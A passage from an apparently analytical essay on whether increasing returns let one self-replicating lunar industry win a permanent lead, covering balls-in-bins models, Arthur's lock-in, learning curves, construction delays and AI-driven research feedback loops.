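Recovery through a better design is far more plausible. When efficiencies differ, Gottfried and Grosskinsky's condition for a large system matches the threshold a smaller actor's design must clear in the deterministic race. In a small industry, luck makes this threshold less exact. A larger actor with a worse design can then win permanently, as can a smaller actor with no advantage.

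The actors' feedback exponents may also differ, for instance because one automates more of its design work. Because the date of infinity is 1/(*εg*), an actor with twice its rival's exponent wins if it is growing more than half as fast as the rival. Such a difference could reverse a very large lead, and an observer who compared only sizes and growth rates would miss it.

### When units arrive in batches

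A growing industry adds more units each year than the year before. *Time-Dependent Balls and Bins Model with Positive Feedback* (Sidorova, 2018) studies a version in which a batch of balls arrives at each step and each ball chooses its bin independently, based on the shares at the start of the step.

With *p* above 1, one bin's share still tends to 100 percent under mild conditions, however fast the batches grow. Strict monopoly can fail if the batches grow extraordinarily fast, because a big enough batch will put a few balls even into a bin with a tiny chance of receiving each one. At *p* = 2, the total must roughly square at every step for this to happen, going from 100 to 10,000 to 100 million. If the total only doubles at each step, the losing bin still eventually stops receiving balls.

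Sidorova contrasts this with earlier work in which each whole batch goes to a single bin. Suppose an industry with two actors, A and B, doubles every round, and one of them gets all of the new capacity, with a chance equal to its current share. There are no increasing returns, since *p* is 1, but A's share *s* still jumps to (*s* + 1)/2 if it wins the round and falls to *s*/2 if it loses. The jumps never become small while both actors hold substantial shares, and one actor's share is certain to approach 100 percent.

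If the balls in each batch choose separately, such dominance never occurs at *p* = 1. A few enormous, indivisible prizes, such as an exclusive contract for all new lunar power, could thus produce a near-monopoly by chance alone. Someone who later saw one dominant actor might wrongly attribute this to increasing returns.

### Arthur's competing technologies

Economists know this kind of irreversibility mainly from Brian Arthur's 1989 article on competing technologies. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page counts more than 13,000 citations of the article and credits it with showing that the old view that markets choose the best technology holds only under certain conditions. Arthur first presented the model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

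Suppose two technologies, X and Y, compete for a long line of adopters. Half the adopters naturally prefer X and half prefer Y, and they arrive in random order. A natural preference is worth 10 points, and each earlier adoption of a technology makes it worth 1 point more to everyone. At first all adopters follow their own taste, so X's lead over Y goes up or down by one at random. Once X leads by 11, it is worth more even to people who naturally prefer Y, so everyone chooses X from then on.

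X's lead is a random walk between two absorbing barriers, and it always hits one of them eventually. In this example, that takes 121 adopters on average. If X reaches its barrier at exactly that point, it has 66 adopters to Y's 55. Its lead is then irreversible, even though its share is only 55 percent. With diminishing returns, the barriers would reflect the walk instead, and the two technologies would share the market.

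Arthur concludes that under increasing returns, minor early events can decide the outcome, which may be inefficient. He also concludes that knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict the outcome, and that small subsidies may fail to change it.

The most disputed claim was that lock-in can be inefficient. Suppose X is worth 10 to its first adopter and Y is worth 9, but each adoption adds 1 to the value of X and 3 to the value of Y. The first adopter picks X. The second then compares 11 with 9 and also picks X, as does everyone after that. If the first adopter had chosen Y, the second would have received 12 instead of 11.

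### Would foresight save the better option?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History*, the economists Margolis and Liebowitz argue that such mistakes should rarely last. They distinguish three kinds of path dependence, which Mises Daily calls degrees. In the first, a decision simply has lasting effects. In the second, people choose with poor information and later regret it. In the third, people settle on an inferior option even though good information about the better one is available. Margolis and Liebowitz consider the first two common and harmless to the case for markets, but argue that the third depends on "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions".

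Their objection assumes that somebody owns Y and can foresee how good it will become. That owner can pay the first adopter a little over 1 point to choose Y. The second adopter would then get 12 points from Y and 10 from X, so the owner can charge nearly 2 points and recover the subsidy. X therefore locks in only if nobody can profit from preventing it.

Arthur's model assumes that adopters cannot wait, that their payoffs do not depend on what later adopters will do, and that nobody sets prices or acts strategically. It also assumes that both technologies are open to all, and Arthur notes that patented methods and trade secrets do not satisfy that assumption.

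Foresight can also strengthen lock-in. If adopters expect X to win, they have a reason to choose X now, even if they would all prefer that everyone used Y. Arthur made this point in the 1989 article. Y having an owner doesn't solve the problem if that owner lacks the money for a long subsidy, or if adopters don't believe its promises.

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) report that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes have no empirical support in private markets, but that less is known outside markets. National space programmes operate largely outside markets. A government can keep an inferior system for prestige or employment, and no investor can buy the programme and correct the mistake.

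Margolis and Liebowitz deny that the *worse* option is likely to win, but their argument doesn't require them to deny that one option takes the whole market. Even with perfect foresight, if *ε* is large, the better industry wins the race between A and B and the other ends up with almost nothing.

### A few large actors in space

In Arthur's model, adopters choose a technology, and many rivals can share the one that wins. *Path Dependence*, an economic history encyclopedia entry, explains that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when neighbouring railways use it too. A gauge can become standard without one railway owning all the track. Likewise, every lunar industry might adopt the same docking port or power standard while ownership stayed divided. Arthur's model fits a contest over standards well, whereas the balls-in-bins model is closer to a contest over who owns the factories.

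The balls-in-bins model gives the same result whether the factories compete for a common stream of customers or each grows on its own clock, so it is a reasonable first model for two self-replicating industries on different parts of the Moon. Its assumption that each actor's growth depends only on its own size is much less secure, since rivals may trade with or copy each other.

The model also assumes that balls never leave their bins. Real factories and equipment wear out, and an accident or attack could destroy a large share of them at once. Such a loss could reverse a lead that is safe under the theorems, which cover only bad luck in where new units go.

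The largest mismatch between the model and the space industry is that the model's bins don't act strategically. Arthur's thousands of adopters would struggle to coordinate, but three space powers could negotiate directly. Suppose A holds 40 units and B and C hold 30 each, with *p* = 2. A is the clear favourite to get the next unit, with a 47 percent chance. If B and C merge their industries completely, they hold 60 units to A's 40, and the increasing returns that protected A's lead now favour them, giving them a 69 percent chance of getting the next unit.

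Such a merger would have to come early, because once the leader is thousands of times larger than its rivals, pooling their industries would make almost no difference. Foresight is therefore most useful when the lead still looks trivial. At that stage, though, a leader with 51 of 100 units has a 59 to 64 percent chance of winning, so the others have little reason to think they are losing.

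## Returns to scale in manufacturing, on Earth and in space

A factory network can grow very fast without its growth rate rising as it gets larger. In the simplest case, constant returns, twice as many mines, smelters and robots make exactly twice as much, so *ε* is zero and A's lead never widens. Economists have good estimates of how fast such an economy could grow, but much poorer estimates of how far real factories would depart from constant returns.

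### An economy that copies itself at a constant rate

Suppose a lunar industry consists only of machine shops and power plants. Each tonne of machine shop makes two tonnes of new equipment a year, of either kind, and needs one tonne of power plant to run. One tonne of each therefore makes two new tonnes a year, so the industry grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year and doubles in about eight months. With too many machine shops it would grow more slowly, because some would stand idle until the power plants caught up.

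The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the best balance for a whole economy. His growth rate, *g*, is the highest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. The matrix *A* gives the materials and services that each industry uses up, *D* the replacements for worn-out plant, and *B* the machines and buildings needed for each unit of yearly output. At the right *g* and the right mix of industries, output exactly covers all three needs. Multiplying *x* by any factor multiplies every term by the same factor, so *g* stays the same at any size.

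Binder derived the yearly doubling by applying this method to the US government's tables for 2017, which track what 402 industries buy from one another, and replacing the workers with robots and computer chips. Robots and chips make up so little of total output that a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly change the result. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

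American factories use methods that suit human workers at human wages. Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months if factories use methods chosen for robots, with no new technology. Automated plants need no offices or payroll departments. They can also use cheap machines that wear out quickly, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Some of the best methods are old. Steel mills in 1947 used more labour and less machinery per tonne than mills do today, which becomes an advantage once labour is cheap.

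A lunar industry would have no coal or oil. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4: Cheap Power* (2026) estimates that replacing fossil fuels with present-day solar panels would lower the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, raising the doubling time from about 7 months to 17. Power generation would become the slowest part of the economy to reproduce, because a solar power system takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself.

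Binder points out that a two-year head start means four times the production if the economy doubles every year. A's lead is only three weeks, so A stays just 1.13 times as large as B even if both industries double every four months.

Growth can also speed up for a while in an economy with constant returns. Binder expects that a newly automated US economy would take about four years to double its electricity generation and only two more to double it again. The economy starts with too many consumer goods and too little heavy industry, and it grows faster as the mix improves. Once the mix is right, the acceleration stops. A lunar industry's growth might speed up in its first few years for the same reason, so early acceleration is weak evidence of increasing returns.

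Binder's yearly figure leaves out the savings from producing at greater volume and the rising cost of raw materials as the best deposits run out. These two effects don't matter much for a rough doubling time, but they determine whether *ε* is above or below zero.

### Fixed costs and the smallest workable factory

The most familiar source of increasing returns is equipment that an industry needs at any size. Such equipment takes up much of a small industry's output, but its share becomes negligible as the industry grows. The 1980 NASA summer study faced this problem in trying to decide how small a lunar factory could be.

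In the design Freitas and Zachary (1981) described, a 100-tonne "seed" lands on the Moon and takes a year to unpack. Five robots pave the site by melting lunar soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight, while others strip-mine a ring around it. Inside the factory, one section extracts chemical elements with acid, another casts and machines parts, and a third assembles them into machines. A canopy of solar cells covers the whole site, a disc 120 metres across, and supplies about 1.7 megawatts. The target was 100 tonnes of new factory a year, but the team chose the one-year copying time as a trial value and did not derive it from the machinery.

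A smaller seed would be cheaper to launch, but many of its parts could not shrink much further. For example, the smallest practical acid-processing plant weighed about a tonne, and the design already called for two plants of 1.25 tonnes each. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the study's published proceedings, concluded that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

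A simple model shows what such a minimum does to a race. Let *F* be the tonnes of equipment that an industry must have but never needs to enlarge, and let only the rest produce new plant:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = u\,(Y-F)$$

If the fixed cost *F* is 20 tonnes, a 100-tonne industry grows at 80 percent of its potential rate *u*, and a 1,000-tonne industry at 98 percent. Growing beyond that barely raises the rate. The productive part, *Y* − *F*, grows exponentially, so if A starts with 104 tonnes and B with 100, the ratio of their sizes approaches 84 to 80. The fixed cost therefore widens A's lead from 4 percent to 5 percent.

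If *F* is 90 tonnes, the same start leads to a ratio of 14 to 10. If *F* is 102 tonnes, A grows and B cannot. Fixed costs therefore decide the outcome only when the rivals start close to the minimum size, and B can solve the problem by landing a few more tonnes.

Velin Yordanov and Georgi Sotirov, of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, simulated a lunar factory that builds simple mining robots, and their results show a threshold of this kind. *Bridging the Silicon Gap for Autonomous Lunar Manufacturing* (Space Settlement Progress, 2026) reports that with 20 to 30 kilowatts of electricity, the factory built no robots in its first 30 days. With 40 kilowatts it built nine, and power was no longer the main limit.

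New thresholds could appear as an industry matures. In the lunar model of Metzger and colleagues, the third generation of machines has to set aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment so that the fourth can build dust-free laboratories for making electronics. A 1,000-tonne industry could spare 80 tonnes more easily than a 200-tonne one. A long series of such thresholds would keep *ε* above zero for longer than a single fixed requirement does.

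Larger plants can also be cheaper to build for their capacity. A tank twice as long, wide and high holds eight times as much but needs only four times as much wall, provided the wall stays equally thick. If all industrial equipment followed this rule, *ε* would be 1/3. But a pressure vessel needs thicker walls as it gets wider, which cancels the saving. Once a plant reaches the largest practical size, the industry has to build another to expand, and returns are constant from then on.

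### Learning curves

Learning could raise the growth rate over a much longer range. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production lowers unit cost by a fixed percentage. If cost halves after *m* doublings, it is proportional to cumulative production to the power −1/*m*. A factory network that can copy its machines at half the cost can make twice as many with the same resources, so its growth rate doubles. In a fast-growing industry most production is recent, which makes cumulative production roughly proportional to present size *Y*. The growth rate is then proportional to *Y*^(1/*m*), and

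$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{m}$$

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, uses this reasoning to estimate how quickly an automated economy would accelerate. They use "industrial explosion" to mean a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They collected estimates of *m* from other industries, and the last column of the table below converts these into *ε*.

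| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost (*m*) | *ε* |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Aggregate economy | 3 | 0.33 |
| Robots | 1 | 1 |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 5 |

Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles, which puts *ε* between 0.2 and 1. A would need 38 doublings to reach a 99 percent share if *ε* is 0.2, but only 11 if it is 1. The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not publish its raw data. Moore's law, the long and rapid improvement in computer chips, is a famous outlier.

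The values for agriculture, the aggregate economy and Moore's law come from Bloom and colleagues (2020), who measured how productivity responds to research effort, not what factories learn by producing more. Their figures apply to a growing industry only if its research grows in step with its output.

Even when costs do fall as cumulative output grows, production may not be the cause. If output doubles and costs fall by 20 percent every two years, experience and the passage of time explain the data equally well. Costs might be falling because of research elsewhere, for instance, in which case A's larger output would give it no advantage over B.

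Falling prices do not always mean that an industry can copy itself faster. American manufacturers became far more productive in the seven decades after 1947, but Binder found that the maximum growth rate their methods could support, if labour were free, fell by more than half. Companies had saved on workers by using more machinery per unit of output, and a self-replicating industry has to copy its machinery. Incentives would differ in robot factories, which might avoid this problem, but learning curves measured in dollars are still an indirect guide to *ε*.

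Differences between parts of the industry pull *ε* towards the bottom of the range. Suppose half the cost of copying an industry halves with every doubling of production, while the other half takes ten doublings to halve. After ten doublings, the first half accounts for almost none of the remaining cost. Growth is four times as fast as at the start, but production must double about ten more times before the growth rate doubles again. *ε* has fallen from about 0.55 to 0.1. Forethought acknowledges this problem, noting that factories or infrastructure with poor learning curves could hold back the rest.

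Cumulative production under Wright's law also includes units already made on Earth. If manufacturers have built 100,000 robots of a given type, the first thousand copies made on the Moon add only 1 percent to the total, which lowers cost by about 0.3 percent at *m* = 3. Machines for refining lunar soil have almost no production history, so A could learn a great deal from its first few. A's early lead in experience would therefore be largest in equipment used only on the Moon, and the value of that lead would depend on whether B could copy what A had learned.

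### Closure removes a limit on growth

Suppose that imports set the limit on growth. If ships deliver *M* tonnes a year and the industry makes a share *c* of its own mass, then

$$\text{new plant per year} = \frac{M}{1-c}$$

An industry that imports 100 tonnes a year can add 1,000 tonnes of plant a year if it makes 90 percent of that mass locally (90 percent closure), and 10,000 tonnes at 99 percent closure. Making a tenth more of each tonne locally therefore lets the same imports support ten times as much new plant.

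This looks like a powerful source of increasing returns, since a larger industry can afford more specialised plants and so make more of its own parts. But imports limit growth severely to begin with. At a constant 90 percent, the industry adds the same 1,000 tonnes every year however large it gets, which corresponds to an *ε* of −1. Suppose instead that the imported share falls as the industry grows, in proportion to *Y*^(−*s*). The yearly addition then rises as *Y^s*, and

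$$\varepsilon = s - 1$$

The imported share must halve each time the industry doubles in size for growth to stay exponential. The growth rate rises only if the share falls faster than that, and it stops rising once imports no longer limit growth.

The actor that reaches full closure first can still gain a lot. Suppose A and B both have 10,000 tonnes and add 1,000 tonnes a year with imported chips. A then opens a chip plant and begins doubling every year, and B opens its own a year later. By then A has 20,000 tonnes and B has 11,000, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. If B then doubles every year too, the ratio stays constant. Its size depends on how long B takes to follow.

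Size is also not the only way to raise closure. Freitas and Gilbreath report how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain all its materials, depending on how many chemical elements its machines contain:

| Mix of materials | Elements | Soil per kilogram of product, for 100 percent closure |
|---|---|---|
| The study's lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US use of non-fuel materials | 28 | 1,631 kg |
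| All of US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

For any of these mixes, the factory could obtain 90 percent of its materials by processing only 2 to 14 kilograms. The last few percent are harder to obtain because some elements are very rare in lunar soil. A factory that extracted all 84 elements could need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath suggested that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 percent, which they called "vitamins". Designers can get most of the way to full closure by using fewer elements, whatever the factory's size.

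In Metzger and colleagues' plan, the first generation of equipment weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It runs on 64 kilowatts and makes about 4 kilograms of parts an hour. Each generation takes two years to build the next. The share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90 percent in the third generation to 95 percent in the fourth, 99 percent in the fifth and 100 percent in the sixth.

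The second generation of equipment is made of crude alloys and weighs 2.5 times as much as equivalent equipment from Earth, so it takes longer to build. The ratio falls to 1.5 in the third generation and to 1 in the fourth. This speeds up growth, but only by a factor of 2.5 in total.

The model is much more sensitive to where the industry lands. Solar power might be available 70 percent of the time on a high ridge near a lunar pole, and 40 percent nearer the equator. The final industry at the 40 percent site would be less than a tenth the size, because the loss compounds over every generation. If B had the better site, it would overtake A despite landing three weeks later.

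Metzger and colleagues warn that the first nation to control such an industry would have a "perpetual lead in industrial power". Their figures support a lead that lasts forever but stays the same in proportion. To be cautious, they leave out economies of scale, and they assume that the industry triples every year after bootstrapping. At that rate, a one-year lead means permanently having three times the rival's industry, while A's three-week lead means having 1.07 times as much.

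The NASA study's forecast is similar. Freitas and Zachary calculated that output could reach about a million tonnes a year within ten years if all existing factories worked together on each new one, compared with about 50,000 tonnes if each factory built a copy of itself. They called this "fast exponential" growth. Under their formula, the time to reach *N* factories is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* years. Growth therefore settles at 2.7-fold a year instead of twofold, so *ε* is still zero.

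### Central factories and worsening ores

Yordanov and Sotirov's simulated lunar factory grew gradually because a single central unit builds all the robots, and the robots cannot build another such unit. The central unit also holds the imported processors and plans all the work, while the robots mine and haul soil for it. In the most optimistic case, lunar material could make up 95 percent of a robot's mass. A larger swarm delivers more soil, but the central unit still builds only one 15-kilogram robot every day or two, so the swarm grows linearly at best.

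An industry could avoid this limit by building many independent sites, each with its own planning and manufacturing, but it would lose the savings from very large plants. If it kept one big plant at its centre while spreading across a flat surface, the average distance to the plant would rise with the square root of the area, and transport would take a growing share of its output. It is therefore hard for a growing lunar industry to have both large plants and short journeys. Copying a site of moderate size is the safe choice, and it gives constant returns.

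Worsening ores push *ε* below zero, though only slightly at first. Mining accounts for about 1 percent of output in Binder's automated economy. If extraction became ten times as expensive, total costs would rise by about 9 percent and growth would slow by about 8 percent. If it became a hundred times as expensive, growth would fall by half.

For common materials, declining ore grades are less of a problem on the Moon than on Earth. By mass, the soil of the lunar plains is about 41 percent oxygen, 20 percent silicon, 13 percent iron and 7 percent aluminium, so a factory could dig up ordinary soil for a very long time before the grade fell. Scarce elements are a bigger problem. The simulated factory produces about 18.5 kilograms of iron a day but only 0.15 kilograms of potassium, which it needs for batteries. According to Space Settlement Progress, when potassium runs short, the factory continues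 to produce metal but robot construction stalls. Metzger and colleagues considered polar ice, the main lunar source of hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen, so limited that industry should move to the asteroids as soon as it could.

### Construction lags

A new factory produces nothing until someone has finished building it. This delay costs little when an industry doubles once a year, but it dominates when an industry doubles every few weeks. Let *K* be the plant in operation, *a* the new plant that each unit makes per year, and *τ* the delay before new plant starts work:

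$$\frac{dK}{dt} = a\,K(t-\tau)$$

The plant that starts work today is what the industry made at time *t* − *τ*, when it was smaller. If *K* grows exponentially at the rate *g*, then substituting *K* = *e^(gt)* gives *g e^(gt)* = *a e^(g(t−τ))*, and therefore

$$g = a\,e^{-g\tau}$$

The fastest large factories on Earth take about six months to build. Materials arrive throughout that time, so the average delay is about three months. The table applies a three-month delay at different levels of capital efficiency, *a*.

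| *a* (per year) | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with delay | Rise in growth rate if *a* doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 days | 310 days | 72% |
| 10 | 25 days | 66 days | 38% |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 27 days | 21% |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 15 days | 14% |

Doubling capital efficiency from 1 to 2 raises the growth rate by about 72 percent, but doubling it from 100 to 200 raises the rate by only about 21 percent. In general, a small percentage improvement in *a* raises *g* by 1/(1 + *gτ*) times that percentage. A learning curve with an *ε* of 1/3 therefore behaves like one with an *ε* of about 0.1 by the time *a* reaches 100, so growth continues to accelerate, but more and more weakly.

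Forethought starts from a one-year doubling time and applies learning curves to a billionfold increase in the number of robots on Earth. With *m* = 3, the doubling time falls to a few hours, but a fixed three-month delay would hold it at about two weeks. Forethought doubts that machines could double in hours. It takes days or weeks as the limit because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

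Delays can shrink as well. If an industry doubles its capital efficiency and halves its delay, its growth rate exactly doubles. *Cheap Power* examines how fast a solar power system could grow if it lasted only one year and used as little material as possible. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the system could generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. When the factories and the time needed to build them are included, the system could double about every 16 days. The estimate assumes abundant robot labour and some technology that nobody yet makes at scale, and it covers only energy. Robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains, which could slow the whole industry's growth.

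Some delays in space would be harder to shorten. *Cheap Power* notes that a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until sunrise, which is hours away on Earth but two weeks away on most of the Moon. Distance would add further delays as the industry spread. If it reached the asteroid belt and its parts spent a year in transit, an *a* of 10 would give a doubling time of about five months, compared with about two months under the three-month delay. Expansion would then have slowed the industry's growth, unless each region could make nearly everything it needed.

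Fixed delays would drastically reduce A's advantage from learning. With an *ε* of 1/3 and no delays, A's three-week lead becomes a ratio of about 3,000 to 1 after A has grown a billionfold. With a constant three-month delay, the ratio stays below 3 to 1. To approach the larger ratio, A would have to cut its construction times about as fast as it improved its machines, from months at the start to hours at the end.

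## Research that speeds up with industrial size and computing power

A learning curve describes improvements that come from production itself. An industry can also use part of its output to research better designs. If better designs make the industry grow faster, and a larger industry can support more research, then its growth rate rises with its size. On Earth, this feedback loop has been limited for more than a century because rich countries can build more factories but do not produce proportionally more scientists. An industry run by AI systems could avoid this limit by building researchers as well as factories.

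### What research adds to the feedback exponent

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let *Q* be the quality of an industry's designs and *N* its research effort:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} \propto N^{\lambda}\,Q^{1-b}$$

The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At *b* = 0, a fixed team would improve designs by the same percentage every year, and at any higher value the percentage falls as designs improve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls these the stepping-on-toes effect and the fishing-out effect, respectively.

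Suppose that manufacturing has constant returns and that the growth rate depends only on design quality, so *dY/dt* = *QY*. The industry spends a fixed share of its yearly output on research, which makes *N* proportional to *QY*. Dividing one growth equation by the other removes time:

$$\frac{dQ}{dY} \propto Q^{\lambda-b}\,Y^{\lambda-1}$$

Once the industry is much larger than it was at the start, the solution is *Q* ∝ *Y^ε*, with

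$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda}{1+b-\lambda}$$

| | *b* = 1 | *b* = 3 | *b* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duplication (*λ* = 1) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Heavy duplication (*λ* = 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The exponent is positive for any *b*, so the industry's growth accelerates no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find, because it can always build more researchers. Scarcity can still cancel this acceleration. If worsening ores or longer journeys lower the growth rate in proportion to *Y*^(−*d*), then with no duplication *ε* is 1/*b* − *d*.

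For the US economy as a whole, *b* is about 3, the value used for the "aggregate economy" row in the table of learning curves. A would need 24 doublings to turn its 51:49 lead into a 99 percent share if there were no duplication, and about 51 doublings if duplication were heavy. So the race depends heavily on *λ*, which economists find hard to measure.

The equation also assumes that designs can improve forever. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding points out that electric motors already run at about 90 percent efficiency and that the best solar panels exceed 40 percent, so neither can improve by orders of magnitude. That limit applies to energy efficiency, but an industry's growth rate depends on how much new plant its existing plant can make in a year. A motor that is already 90 percent efficient might still become ten times quicker to build.

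### When several loops reinforce one another

An economy has many kinds of research, and progress in one helps the others. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out when growth in such an economy becomes explosive, meaning superexponential. Some feedback loops are technological, as when better chips speed up software research. Others are economic, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

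The exact condition for explosive growth is that the largest eigenvalue of a table of elasticities is greater than 1. For every pair of stocks, such as chips and software, the table gives the percentage by which the yearly addition to one rises when the other rises by 1 percent.

For example, in the simple industry above with *λ* = 1 and *b* = 3, the yearly addition to plant is proportional to *QY* and the yearly improvement in designs to *Y/Q*. If plant rises by 1 percent and design quality by 0.41 percent, the addition to plant rises by 1.41 percent and the improvement in designs by 0.59 percent. Each addition rises by about 1.4 times the percentage increase in the stock it adds to, so both growth rates go up. The eigenvalue is this ratio of about 1.4, and growth would be exponential if it were exactly 1.

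To apply the condition, Davidson and colleagues needed three things: the share of income that goes to labour, the strength of diminishing returns in each field of research, and the share of tasks that AI performs. Their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives the main results:

- If AI performs the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share reaches 13 percent.
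- At 8 percent, the economy's steady growth rate doubles.
- Automating a task in chip research counts several times as much as automating one in the production of final goods, because chip research has met much weaker diminishing returns than other fields.

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of work elsewhere led to infinite output within six years. An economy just past the threshold for this kind of growth could take many decades to reach infinite output.

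The 13 percent figure is low partly because the model lets tasks substitute for one another fairly easily. If people still had to do some essential tasks, those tasks would limit overall progress. For example, if people had to do a tenth of the work, machines that finished the rest instantly would make the whole job only ten times as fast. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important but show that growth can stay explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

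A self-replicating lunar industry would have automated nearly all its tasks, so it would be far beyond 13 percent. Its bottleneck would be something it could not make, such as imported chips.

### Twelve thousand years of world output

Roodman fitted his hyperbolic curve to world output, the longest record of an economy speeding up as it grows. He added random shocks to the equation to represent events such as plagues and wars, then simulated 10,000 alternative histories. Half of them had reached infinite output by 1527. In simulations that start from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side.

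The feedback exponent follows from the figures in his essay for Open Philanthropy. On the fitted curve, output reaches $500 trillion ten years before it becomes infinite and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, a 61-fold rise. Hyperbolic output is proportional to the remaining time raised to the power −1/*ε*, so 10^(1/*ε*) = 61 and *ε* is about 0.56. With that exponent, A's 51:49 lead would become a 99 percent share after only 16 doublings.

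But the figure measures the strength of this feedback for the whole world, where societies traded and copied one another's inventions. The feedback would have been weaker in a country that relied on its own ideas.

Roodman also tested the model and found that it fits some periods badly. For each date, he fitted the equation to earlier data only and checked where actual output fell in the range of simulated outcomes. If the model were good, the results would be spread evenly across that range. Output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and all four values from 1990 onwards were low. Vinding's main objection to the model is that almost every value from 1600 to 1970 is in the high percentiles, while every value since 1980 is in the low ones, with the percentiles generally falling further over time.

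Vinding is right that this is a poor basis for a forecast. Whether it also counts against the feedback itself depends on why growth stopped accelerating. Tom Davidson offers an explanation in a report on explosive growth, also for Open Philanthropy. Until about 1880, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Then families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, so extra output no longer produced extra researchers. Income per head in those countries has since grown steadily at about 2 percent a year. Davidson assigns a weight of about 75 percent to the family of models in which the number of researchers has grown just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

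On this account, the research equation predicts the slowdown once *N* stops responding to *Y*, and AI researchers would restore the link. The account is plausible, but it rests on one historical change, and the output figures for early periods are largely guesswork. Most economists do not expect growth to accelerate again. In the survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth per head would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. However, the experts were shown figures only for the twentieth century and were not asked about AI.

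### Better software, better chips, more chips

AI research has a feedback loop of its own, or rather several. AI systems can write better algorithms, so that the same chips run more and better AI researchers. They can design better chips. And they can earn or produce the means to build more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each of these would be enough, on its own, to keep progress accelerating:

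| Loop | Physical industry it needs | Odds that it suffices alone |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | none beyond existing chips and power | about 50% |
| Better chips | new equipment in chip plants | about 65% |
| More chips | more chip plants, power stations and mines | about 80% |

The odds are judgements. The loops with better odds are also slower. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the software loop could run its course in months, while other loops might take 5 to 20 years. A country or company could therefore gain a large lead in software before physical growth changed much.

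Software has the worst odds because the number of chips is fixed. Let *Q* now stand for the efficiency of the software. Doubling it lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *N* is proportional to *Q*, and the research equation becomes

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} \propto Q^{1+\lambda-b}$$

Growth accelerates only if *λ* is greater than *b*. In the self-replicating industry, growth accelerated whatever the value of *b*, because new plant kept adding researchers. Here only better software adds researchers, and it has to add them faster than ideas become harder to find.

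*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI makes AI research productive enough for progress to sustain itself. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. It measures AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, where a one-point gain corresponds to roughly 15 percent better algorithms. For progress to sustain itself, each point must therefore make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain per point at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, and they think it is rising.

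At 9 percent, the loop has about three-fifths of the strength it needs, but this estimate could easily change. One study puts progress in algorithms at tenfold a year when it counts every stage of training. If that is right and research inputs have only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the loop is already past it. Research inputs may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

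A self-sustaining loop might still help only with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that raise economic output, and progress in the narrow ones could accelerate without similar progress in the broad ones. For a lunar industry, it matters whether AI gets better at designing smelters, which have to be built and run to be tested. Cunningham and colleagues also expect spurts of growth that end when the easy improvements run out. For example, a program that already uses 50 percent of its chips' capacity can at most double its speed on those chips.

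### Running the researchers and running their experiments

AI research uses computing power to run the AI systems that generate ideas and write code, and to run experiments, mostly trial versions of new models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its products, with the rest going into experiments and other training that never reached a product.

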